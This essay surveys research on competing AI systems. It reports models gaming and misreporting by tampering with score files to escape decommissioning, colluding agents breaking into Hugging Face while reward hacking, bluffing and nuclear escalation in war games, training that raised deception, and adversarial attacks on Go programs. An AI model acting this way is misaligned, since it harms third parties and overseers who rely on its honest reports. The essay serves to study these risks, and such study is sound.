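Christiano's assumption is plausible because many resources are useful for almost any purpose. If an unaligned AI gets ahead by building power stations and chip factories, an aligned AI can build them too and decide later what to do with them. Suppose aligned AIs start with 90% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI has 10%. The aligned AIs can divide their resources into nine parts, each as large as the unaligned AI's share. If they copy the unaligned AI's strategy with each part and do equally well, they will still have 90% at the end.

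If almost every AI needs the same things, an aligned AI can know what to gather without having bad goals. These convergent subgoals therefore support optimism here, although Turchin and Denkenberger used them to argue for danger.

Christiano also listed ways the assumption could fail. An unaligned AI can threaten people, and an aligned AI has more to lose from this because it cares about those people. The unaligned AI may also manipulate the humans an aligned AI serves, and may serve no humans who could be manipulated in return. Some values are also harder to pursue than others. Helping people live well is harder than making as many solar panels as possible, because nobody can measure how well people are living by counting.

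Another difference is that people care about the present as well as the distant future, so they will spend some of their resources now. Christiano thought this might give unaligned AI a one-time advantage without changing his basic conclusion. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these debates, objected that even a one-time advantage could make humanity lose much of the future's potential value. Christiano agreed that he was worried about people neglecting the long term, and added that they might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

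Dai's main objection was that an AI that defers to its users will respect their mistakes, while an unaligned rival will take advantage of them. Christiano answered that he had in mind an AI that gathers influence for its users and makes sure they stay in control of it, not one that follows narrow instructions such as "start a car company". Dai replied that Christiano seemed to rely on narrow instructions when arguing that such an AI was safe, and on broad ones when arguing that it was competitive.

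Dai's objection is particularly serious for military AI. A system that waits for an officer to approve each strike is easier to control, but it can't copy a rival that doesn't wait. If a rival wins through fraud or terror, a friendly AI can't do the same and stay friendly. Christiano agreed with Dai that researchers could try to make the strategy-stealing assumption true.

Aligned AI may have an early advantage of its own. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI that works with its owners will improve faster than one that has to escape from them, partly because the owners can help when it crashes. But they expect those owners to be militaries or to want dominance, so an AI could have this advantage without being friendly to anyone else.

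### What a small handicap does over time

Safety measures that slow an AI system's growth only slightly can matter a great deal if they slow it in every period. Suppose two AI systems start with equal resources. One grows by 10% per period, and the other grows by 9% because it spends time on safety checks. After t periods, the first has (1.10/1.09)^t times the resources of the second.

| Periods | Faster system's share | Safer system's share |
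|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 61% | 39% |
| 100 | 71% | 29% |
| 200 | 86% | 14% |
| 500 | 99% | 1% |

A one-off loss of resources is much less harmful than slower growth. If the safer system gives up 10% of its resources at the start and then grows by 10% per period, like its rival, it keeps 47% of the total forever. Developers should therefore worry less about a safeguard that takes a lot of resources to build than about one that slows every later step, such as human approval of each action.

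A falling share doesn't necessarily harm the safer system. After 100 periods, it has about 5,500 times the resources it started with, which may be plenty for the people it serves. The loss of share matters most if the faster system can use its advantage to attack, or if both compete for something that doesn't grow, such as land. The calculation also assumes constant growth rates. If the checks prevent a single accident that would have destroyed a third of the system's resources, they make up for about 44 periods of slower growth.

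### Does selection favour selfish AI?

The same arithmetic can apply to a whole population of AI systems. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition will spread selfish traits among AIs even if many developers want safe ones. Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, used three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

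1. Individuals differ from one another.
2. New individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. Some kinds spread faster than others.

AI systems can undergo natural selection without genes, because they differ in their goals and abilities, developers base new models on old ones, and customers use some models far more than others. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Google's Chrome spread because people preferred it, and Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with a browser that shares Chrome's underlying technology.

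He expects selection to favour AIs with weaker restraints because they have more options. An AI that must only avoid getting caught breaking the law can do things that an AI that must never break it can't. It may rarely break the law, but it will outperform the more restrained AI whenever breaking the law is useful. Operators are also more likely to shut down an AI that is easy to switch off than one they have come to depend on, so the AIs they depend on survive. He thinks this could happen quickly because AI systems can change much faster than animals.

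Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that helps an AI spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends it. He says an AI that takes over a person's job is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build smarter AIs that happen to be harder to understand. This definition is so broad that a tractor that replaces farm workers is selfish in almost the same sense. Selection for selfishness is therefore easy to predict, but it is alarming only if selection also favours deceiving people or resisting shutdown, which is a stronger claim.

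Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) complained that Hendrycks drew extreme conclusions from verbal arguments, and asked for a formal model like those in biology and economics. The growth example can be turned into a crude model. Suppose unrestrained AIs grow by 10% per period and restrained ones by 9%, and each period people find a fraction m of the unrestrained AIs and retrain them to be restrained. The unrestrained share p stays constant when 1.10(1 − m) = 1.09 + 0.01p, which gives p = 1 − 110m.

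Without retraining, unrestrained AIs eventually take over. If people retrain 0.5% of them per period, their share settles at 45%. If people retrain more than about 0.9%, they die out. Modest correction can therefore defeat a small advantage, but only if people can find the systems that need correcting. If nine in ten unrestrained AIs hide their behaviour successfully, inspectors retrain only 0.1% of them instead of 1%, and the unrestrained share settles at 89%. A larger advantage requires more correction. If unrestrained AIs grow by 20% per period, people must retrain more than 9% of them each period to eliminate them.

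### Customers and laws also select

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but reject Hendrycks's conclusion. They point out that dog breeding meets the conditions too, yet breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and gentleness, and aggressive dogs often die young or never breed. They argue that blind selection produces selfish animals, but that when people choose which animals reproduce, the results depend on what those people want. At present, people make that choice for AI; GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild.

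They also answer the worry that market competition will make developers careless. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want safety, governments regulate it and accidents are expensive. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades.

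These comparisons work less well for weapons. An airline's customers suffer if their plane crashes, but the people most at risk from an unsafe weapon are often not the ones who buy it. An army will want a weapon that doesn't harm its own soldiers, but it may care much less about people on the other side. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge part of this problem. If armed forces choose the most lethal AIs, those AIs will be domesticated in the technical sense but still dangerous, like dogs bred to fight.

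Boudry and Friederich consider two other differences between AI and aircraft. AI has far more uses, so regulators can't list every way it might fail, and engineers don't fully understand how it works. They reply that farmers bred crops for centuries without knowing about DNA, yet their selection wasn't blind. This is true, but dog breeders could see whether their dogs bit people, whereas an AI may behave well only while people are watching.

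They respond that an AI would already have to be somewhat selfish to hide its motives from the people selecting it, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. But the selfishness could come from another source, such as the convergent subgoals that their paper deliberately sets aside. They also grant that a catastrophe caused by deceptive AI would be just as bad even if it didn't result from Darwinian selection.

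Hendrycks and his critics Boudry and Friederich largely agree on the worst case. Boudry and Friederich think that if AIs escaped human control and began to copy themselves and compete for computing power and money, selection could make them selfish and dangerous. They call this going feral. But they doubt that very intelligent AIs would let blind evolution shape them, since such AIs could plan their own development. A single AI might manage that, but if several rivals each planned their own development, those whose plans made them spread faster would still become more common.

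### Cooperation and a large lead

Rivals that expect to meet again have a reason to cooperate, so selection doesn't always favour the most ruthless. In the earlier example of two developers, each got 3 if both kept a safeguard, 4 for dropping it alone and 1 if both dropped it. Suppose they play repeatedly, with a chance w of another round after each one, and each will drop its safeguard for good if the other does. A developer that keeps its safeguard can expect a total of 3/(1 − w), while one that drops it can expect 4 + w/(1 − w). Keeping it is at least as good whenever w is one third or more.

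This works better for trade than for war, because a company that cheats a partner has to face that partner again, while an attacker that destroys its rival doesn't. Cooperation among AIs may also leave people out. Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms behind altruism in nature, such as returning favours, will make AIs altruistic towards humans, and thinks they might backfire. But he accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition his argument depends on.

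A large enough lead would also remove the pressure. Hendrycks imagines a company, OpenMind, that discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it on such reasonable terms that others have little incentive to build their own. Nearly all advanced AI then reflects the intentions of one careful group of researchers, so selection has little variation to act on. He considers this highly improbable because he expects many AIs with different specialities. It would also require the researchers to stay trustworthy after becoming extremely powerful.

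A smaller lead would still give a safe AI time. If it starts with 90% of the resources and grows by 9% per period while its rival grows by 10%, it keeps more than half of the total for about 240 periods, or 20 years if a period is a month. If its developers found a way in that time to keep it equally safe without slowing its growth, its share would stop shrinking. It could also use its lead to stop the rival from growing, but that would require the kind of control over others that Turchin and Denkenberger fear.

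## How do current AI systems behave when they compete or are put in a conflict?

In most experiments so far, competing language models escalate, mislead or cheat more than their developers would want, especially when told that losing would be disastrous. Developers don't yet train these models to deal strategically with competing or hostile agents, so how the models behave in a contest is largely a by-product of other training. But most of the evidence comes from games in which researchers wrote the roles and set the stakes. A model may only have been playing the role it was given, the prompt may have caused the result, and people in the same position might have done no better.

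### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but their actions don't fit together. Conflict happens when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. Examples include wars, overfishing and the earlier case of two developers who both drop a safeguard. Collusion happens when agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, as when pricing programs together keep prices high.

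Aligning each AI with its own user doesn't prevent conflict. Two systems that faithfully serve rival armies have the same reasons to fight as the armies do. Hammond's team expects miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and predicting one another. But conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents are also better at pursuing selfish aims.

Researchers used two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to show that AI systems with the same goal can fail to coordinate. They trained one copy on American driving rules, which have drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian conventions, which in this experiment meant pulling over to the left. Although both models were trying to help the ambulance, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for a pair without the special training.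 This is unsurprising because the researchers had taught them opposite rules, and a human driver abroad could often watch the other cars and copy them. But two allied armies could easily buy systems with incompatible rules from different suppliers, and the systems would have no time to agree on a shared rule when making split-second decisions.

On conflict, Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a 2024 test in which 15 language models managed shared fish stocks, pastures and pollution limits. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. To see how quickly a shared resource can collapse, suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to 100 tonnes. Five boats can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 15, the stock falls to 25 tonnes and recovers to 50, and the boats empty the lake the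 next month.

People overfish too, so the models' failures aren't unique to AI. But some human communities have sustained fisheries and pastures for generations, usually by agreeing on rules and punishing those who broke them.

### Models at war

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight simulated countries. All five models they tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the US and China to language models and national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, according to a summary by Kenneth Payne, a strategy specialist at King's College London. How the researchers framed the scenario also strongly affected the models' choices.

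Payne (2026) thought the earlier war games were too short or too simple to show how reputation and trust develop. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne ran 21 longer games in which AI models played the leaders of two nuclear powers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself.

In each turn, the model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, then publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each option for his analysis, with 450 marking the first use of nuclear weapons on the battlefield and 1,000 marking all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions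 of the options. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and told only the side responsible that this was an accident.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached battlefield nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

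The wins exclude games that models played against themselves. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes. Eight of the 30 options involved conceding something, and no model chose any of these, even when losing badly. The mildest option any model chose was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of moves.

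GPT-5.2 changed most between games without a deadline and games with one. Without a deadline, it usually signalled and showed restraint, and lost because its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. Its peak in these games was typically 175 on Payne's scale, well short of using a nuclear weapon. With a deadline, its peak was typically 900, and it used nuclear weapons in every game.

Payne suspects that OpenAI's training with human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate but didn't rule escalation out, so the prospect of certain defeat could overcome the reluctance. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. Whatever the cause, a tester who had watched only the games without a deadline would have badly misjudged the model.

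### How much did the script matter?

Payne's prompts pushed the models towards aggression. They gave each model a leader with a personality to play, and described one of the leaders as unpredictable. Payne nicknames Gemini "The Madman", partly because it called its unpredictability a useful tool, but Claude wrote something very similar when it played the same leader. In some scenarios, the model playing the rising power was also told that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this line when it decided to press its advantage.

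Different models behaved very differently with the same script, so the script can't explain everything. In a scenario about defending an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening a strategic nuclear strike within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing, although one side slowly lost territory. Payne and a colleague found similar differences in 2025, when earlier models from the same three companies played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, a simple game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's model played ruthlessly, OpenAI's models cooperated even when others exploited them, and Anthropic's played flexibly.

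The effect of deadlines is less certain than the effect of the model. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so games with a deadline also had a different story. The samples are also small. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against other models, all six would have landed in the eight deadline games about 3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out, particularly since Payne wasn't testing only this comparison. The jump in how far GPT-5.2 escalated is stronger evidence than its wins. Payne has published his code, so others could settle the question by running the same crisis with and without a deadline.

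His claim that the models deceived one another spontaneously also needs qualifying. The rules had them state an intention and choose an action separately, which encouraged bluffing but didn't require it. Claude bluffed systematically. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced 70% of the time.

GPT-5.2's most dramatic "betrayal" is a weaker example, because its choice matched what it had announced. After 18 fairly restrained turns, it announced and chose an expanded nuclear campaign against Gemini, and the simulation's accident rule turned that choice into all-out nuclear war. Payne describes the devastating attack as exploiting a reputation for restraint.

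The same rule caused GPT-5.2's other all-out war. Only Gemini deliberately chose one. GPT-5.2 would pass a safety test that required only that it never choose all-out nuclear war, but its opponents' cities would still have been destroyed. A commander who relies on a model to stop one step short of catastrophe also has to rely on the people and machinery that carry out its orders.

Claude never reached all-out war in the 14 sides it played, counting both sides of the game against itself. This is weak evidence that Claude has a firm limit, because even if the games were independent, 14 sides without all-out war would only rule out an all-out war rate above about 20%, at 95% confidence.

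Payne's games had no human players. Real leaders have avoided using nuclear weapons in every crisis since 1945, but comparing models with them is biased against the models, because players who know that nobody will die may be much more willing to use nuclear weapons. Lamparth's comparison is fairer because the experts were also playing a game, and they still showed more restraint than the models. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that held back Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also points out that 80 years without nuclear war may partly be luck.

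### What the games imply for a restrained AI

GPT-5.2's defeats seem to support the worry that a friendly AI would lose to less scrupulous rivals. In the games without a deadline, it had 57% of the nuclear weapons, but this didn't help because its opponents didn't expect it to use them. But the game rewarded territory and dominance. For the people living in the two countries, losing a province slowly might be much better than winning a nuclear exchange, and a friendly AI would have to take that into account.

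Restraint also worked when both sides showed it, as in the 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2. Two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished their war by the seventh. Each treated the other's threats as credible, and Payne thinks this made them escalate faster. Payne's copies could only announce their intentions, and each had orders to serve its own state, so the game doesn't directly test Yudkowsky's claim about two copies of one Friendly AI. But it shows that using the same model on both sides doesn't by itself prevent escalation.

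### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Competition can also change a model through training, if developers keep whatever wins. In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou (2025) tested this by having small language models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for an audience simulated by another model. They then trained these models on what the audience preferred and compared the new texts with the old ones.

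| Contest | Gain from training | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These are relative changes, so the largest one may sound worse than it is. If 2 in 100 posts contained disinformation at first, a 188.6% rise would bring that to almost 6 in 100. Even so, the trade in every row is bad for the public.

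Role-playing explains less of this misconduct than it does of the behaviour in the war games. Nobody asked the models to play a dishonest salesman, and they misbehaved even though their instructions told them to stay truthful. The pressure came from training, which rewarded persuasion and didn't penalise lies. The misconduct occurred in the task the models were trained to do, whereas in emergent misalignment bad behaviour spreads to unrelated subjects.

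The experiment resembles, on a small scale, the selection that Hendrycks described. People chose the more successful texts, and deception increased although nobody had selected for it on purpose. The result also fits the reply from his critics, Boudry and Friederich, that the outcome depends on what people select for. A developer could also score the texts for accuracy, but might give up some of the extra sales.

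The experiment's main weakness is that its audience is simulated. A model playing a customer can't return a faulty product or warn friends, so a misleading pitch may work better in the experiment than in a real shop. Human advertisers and politicians also exaggerate when it works. The results don't establish that models do so more readily than people, but a model can write thousands of pitches in the time a person takes to write one.

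### A contest to survive training

In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) made models compete more directly. They trained three copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on programming problems at the same time. They told each copy that the developers would permanently decommission all but the one with the highest recorded accuracy, and they named the files that held all three scores. The training system ran whatever code the models wrote, so a model could change a score by adding a few lines to its code.

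The copies started with recorded accuracies of 0.75, 0.80 and 0.70, and the researchers repeated the training ten times for each. All three copies sometimes tampered with the records, but the two that started behind did so much more than the leader. In one case, the two trailing copies inflated their own scores and the leader lowered a rival's.

The three copies' instructions differed in wording as well as in scores, and the wording may have caused some or all of the difference in cheating. The copy in last place read that it was in an "Urgent Crisis" and that the leader was its "Primary Target", while the leader read that it should defend its position. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that an AI cheats more when it is losing, in the way that GPT-5.2 escalated more when it faced defeat. A cleaner experiment would give every copy identical text and change only the scores.

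The training probably didn't teach the models to cheat, because it rewarded them only for solving the programming problem. In a related test with one model, the share of harmful answers fell quickly under this reward. The model was too weak to follow the background instructions and solve the problem well at the same time, so its harmful answers often scored badly. When the researchers added a reward for following those instructions, the share rose. A more capable model might manage both tasks, and then the ordinary reward would no longer discourage the tampering.

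In their main tests, Zhang and colleagues counted a whole training run as risky if even one answer did something harmful, and a run could contain hundreds of answers. This may also make misconduct look more common than it is. If each answer had a 0.5% chance of tampering, a run of 640 answers would have a 96% chance of being counted as risky. The measure is sensible if one altered file can ruin an evaluation, but a high share of risky runs doesn't mean that the model cheats in most of its answers.

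Those main tests covered eight small models, one at a time. The researchers gave each model background information that might lead it to misbehave, without suggesting any wrongdoing. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did something harmful in 74.4% of runs. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, did so in 5.8% of runs when it reasoned step by step before answering. Its rate rose to 69.2% when the team put the same information in a file that the model came across while working. In the earlier runs, it had apparently worked on the programming problem and ignored the background text. A low rate of misconduct can therefore result from a model overlooking information, and may not last when the model gets a different kind of task.

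Ordinary safety training didn't reliably fix the problem. Training the models to refuse harmful requests greatly reduced it in two Qwen models but made little difference in Llama. The team didn't test any large models.

People falsify records under similar pressure. In 2011, state investigators in Georgia reported that teachers and principals in dozens of Atlanta schools had corrected pupils' answers on standardised tests, in a system that punished schools for missing their targets. The comparison makes the models' behaviour less strange, but it shouldn't reassure developers, because models are supposed to be easier to control than a school district and the only pressure on these ones was a paragraph of text.

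### Learning to deal with adversaries

If lack of training is part of the problem, practice against opponents should help. Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CONSCIENTIA*, using a simplified simulation of New York City. 150 "blue" agents had to reach a destination, while 100 "red" agents tried to talk them into passing advertising billboards. The blue agents couldn't tell who was red. All 250 began as copies of Qwen3-4B, another small model. After each of ten rounds, the researchers labelled examples of behaviour as desirable or undesirable and trained both sides on them.

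Practice helped the blue agents only modestly. The share that reached their destination rose from 46.0% to 57.3% in the last round, which was the most successful. The safest round was an earlier one, the eighth, when the share that passed a billboard was at its lowest, 70.7%.

Sinha and colleagues attribute most of the blue agents' failures to delayed or indirect steering, in which an agent ends up at a billboard some time after the conversation. Testing whether a model refuses a single bad request would miss this. In every round, the blue agents rejected more than 90% of the red agents' suggestions to go straight to a billboard. Even so, small failure rates can add up. An agent that rejects 90% of bad suggestions and hears 12 of them has a 72% chance of accepting at least one.

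The agents learned to trust more selectively. In later rounds they followed more of the good advice from other blue agents, so they weren't protecting themselves just by ignoring everyone. This matters for any friendly AI that has to work with allies, because trusting nobody would protect it from manipulation but also prevent it from cooperating.

The researchers instructed the red agents to be hostile, so their hostility isn't evidence of how models behave by nature. The blue agents' weakness is more informative, but the measure of it is crude because it counts every visit to a billboard, including those an agent would have made by chance or through its own bad navigation. When the team asked three other models to judge how far agents had been manipulated, the judges agreed only weakly, which suggests that manipulation is hard to recognise even with a full record of the journey. A person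 who knows Manhattan would probably find the way more often than a small language model, though people also follow bad directions from strangers who sound confident.

### Unwanted cooperation in the Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated even though OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined their conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

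METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, more than to steal the answers. Their motive was closer to reward hacking than to hostility towards Hugging Face. The motive makes little difference to the victim, but it matters for prevention, because an agent without hostility or any wish for power may still attack an outside company if the attack might help it score well.

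In Hammond's classification, this is nearest to collusion, because the agents worked together where their developer wanted them to work separately. The GovSim models often failed to cooperate when they had to give up some of their own catch. OpenAI's agents did not have to give anything up, since one agent's discovery about the scoring program could help all the others. Agents with the same task may therefore find it easy to cooperate against a rule that hinders them all.

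This incident avoids some of the doubts about the simulated wars, because the company was real and nobody had told the agents to play a reckless leader or to attack the company. But the task was a hacking test, which did push them toward an attack, since an agent in such a test may treat any computer it can reach as part of the exercise. This could explain why the agents chose that method, but it doesn't excuse it, because a military system could make the same mistake about where an exercise ends.

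Human contestants also cheat, and some share answers. But anyone who tried to recruit 700 of them for a real break-in would run a serious risk of being reported. Large groups of people are hard to lead into crime partly because their members have different loyalties and fears. Agents built on the same model may vary much less in these ways. A developer who tests them one at a time won't find out what they do when hundreds of them can talk to each other.

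## Can a safety property be made to hold against an opponent that adapts?

Engineers can make a safety property hold against an adapting opponent only within limits they state in advance, and an enemy has a strong incentive to look for attacks outside those limits. Some of the clearest evidence comes from the board game Go, where researchers have spent years trying to protect superhuman programs from opponents that can beat them but lose to human amateurs. Their defences usually stop known attacks but fail against newly trained opponents.

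### The form of a guarantee

A safety guarantee has the form "system S keeps property P in every environment of class E". An environment is everything outside the system that can affect what it does, such as the weather, its sensor readings, its orders and the behaviour of other parties. In the earlier example of the border drones, P was "never fires first" and E was the kind of incident the simulator produced. The guarantee doesn't cover incidents outside E, and it lapses if someone changes S.

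Rare failures become much more dangerous when an enemy searches for them. Suppose that 10 of a million possible border incidents would make the drones fire first. If incidents happen at random, the chance of meeting one of those 10 in the next 1,000 incidents is about 1%. But if the enemy has a copy of the control program and tries 10,000 different incidents a day in its own simulator, it will find the first of the 10 in about nine days on average. It can then stage that incident whenever it wants the drones to fire first, even though nobody has changed the drones.

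A low average failure rate is therefore a weak guarantee against a rival. A stronger guarantee has to cover every case in E or specify how much effort an attacker would need. Safes come with the second kind. In the US, a TL-30 rating means that the door withstood 30 minutes of attack with tools in a test. An attacker with more time may still open the safe, so the owner also needs guards who can arrive within half an hour.

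### How a weak player beats a superhuman program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, capture each other's stones by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. KataGo is the strongest freely available Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, called an adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could see how KataGo would respond to any position, but they didn't use its weights.

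Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without look-ahead. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. By the 3/n rule, this was good evidence that it would win fewer than 3 games in 1,000.

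The researchers then trained a new adversary against the protected KataGo. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without look-ahead, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. The earlier arithmetic was correct only for the first adversary.

The new adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't drop until one move before it loses the ring. More search helps, but even with ten million search steps per move, which would take over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

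Amateurs can beat this adversary, so it isn't a strong player. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

By contrast, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, needed a two-stone head start to beat a later version of KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. He concentrated on territory in the deciding game, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). A program's strength in normal play is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against someone who has studied its weaknesses.

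### Attempts to repair the Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, KataGo had improved enough that the original adversary won none of 50 games against it. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of 400 games with a slightly different ring.

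In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences. The first was the developers' own method, which by then included more of these positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness. The table includes the two earlier repairs, and its last column gives the program's search steps per move against the new adversary.

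| Defence | Wins by a known adversary | Wins by a new or retrained adversary | Search steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0 of 1,000 | 95.7% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 0 of 50 | 47% | 4,096 |
| More ring positions, May 2024 | None | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few in 100 | 42% | 65,536 |
| Different type of network | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

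Most of the successful attacks were still versions of the ring. But one adversary used an unrelated attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, to win 91% of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 search steps. KataGo's developer added examples of this attack and a newer ring attack to the training in February 2024. The adversary that won 56% of its games against the May version came after that.

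Rings rarely form when KataGo plays against itself, and they come in a huge number of variants that differ in size, surroundings and contents. KataGo can learn to handle one variant and still misjudge another. A human beginner who understands the idea can defend against all of them.

The defences did increase the computing power an attack needed. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of its work, reports that a retrained ring adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 search steps but only 27% at 65,536. Another adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power of the program it attacked, won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 steps. At 4,096 steps it won 4%, and more training had stopped helping. So the nine rounds gave some protection against attacks that used little computing power, but an attacker using 26% of the defender's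 computing power could still win often.

Tseng and colleagues also found that, in the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. This is a reason for hope, because if researchers could find attacks with less computing power, they might be able to train a program against enough of them that it would resist the rest too. The team also suggested defences that keep updating while an attacker is still learning.

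A later design combines both types of network. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that the design cut a known ring adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. This is an improvement, but earlier defences did even better against known adversaries and still lost to new ones.

Robots show a similar pattern. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes eight generations of attack and defence on a driving system and a humanoid robot. New attacks beat old defences, new defences restored some of the lost protection, and some failures persisted throughout. The study included only one run on each platform, so the results don't show how often this happens.

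Go programs should be easy to defend, because the rules allow only a limited set of moves and the programs are already far better than people. In one way, defending them may be harder than defending a system in war, because the researchers could practise against a frozen copy of their target for as long as they liked, and an enemy may not have one. Language models face a much wider range of inputs than Go programs. Developers have made their safeguards much harder to get past, but skilled attackers in 2026 can still do so consistently.

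### Proof instead of testing

If testing can't cover every case, a proof might. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed an approach called Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
2. A specification states which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier proves that the AI will meet the specification if the world behaves as the model describes, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it won't.

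In the terms used above, the specification is P and the world model determines E. The approach is attractive because a proof covers every case in E, including those that nobody thought to test, so an opponent who searches inside E will find no violation of P. A simple program can check even a long proof, so people don't have to trust whoever wrote it, including an AI.

Proof has worked for some military software. In a DARPA programme in the 2010s, engineers rebuilt an unmanned helicopter's software around a core whose main security properties they had proved. Professional hackers who were given control of a less important part of the system couldn't reach the flight controls. But that proof was about code, which is much easier to describe mathematically than a battlefield.

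In wartime, the world model would have to include what the enemy might do. Suppose German engineers had proved in June 1943 that a radar-guided gun would fire only at aircraft. In late July, British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped clouds of foil strips that produced false echoes on German radar. The proof would still have been mathematically valid, but its world model would no longer have been accurate.

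The critics' main objection is that a world model can't cover weapons and tricks that the enemy hasn't invented yet. Großmann (2026) makes a similar point about alignment in general in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work is harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on almost the same binding. Whether the AI should have helped therefore depends on a fact that didn't exist when it did the work.

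Supporters could answer that the model doesn't need to predict inventions if it assumes the enemy can do anything within broad physical limits, such as producing any pattern of false radar echoes. A proof based on that model would cover the foil strips. But it would probably work only for a gun that never fired on radar evidence alone, and such a gun might miss real bombers at night. The more the model allows the enemy to do, the less the system can safely do, and no army will buy a weapon that is provably safe only because it never fires.

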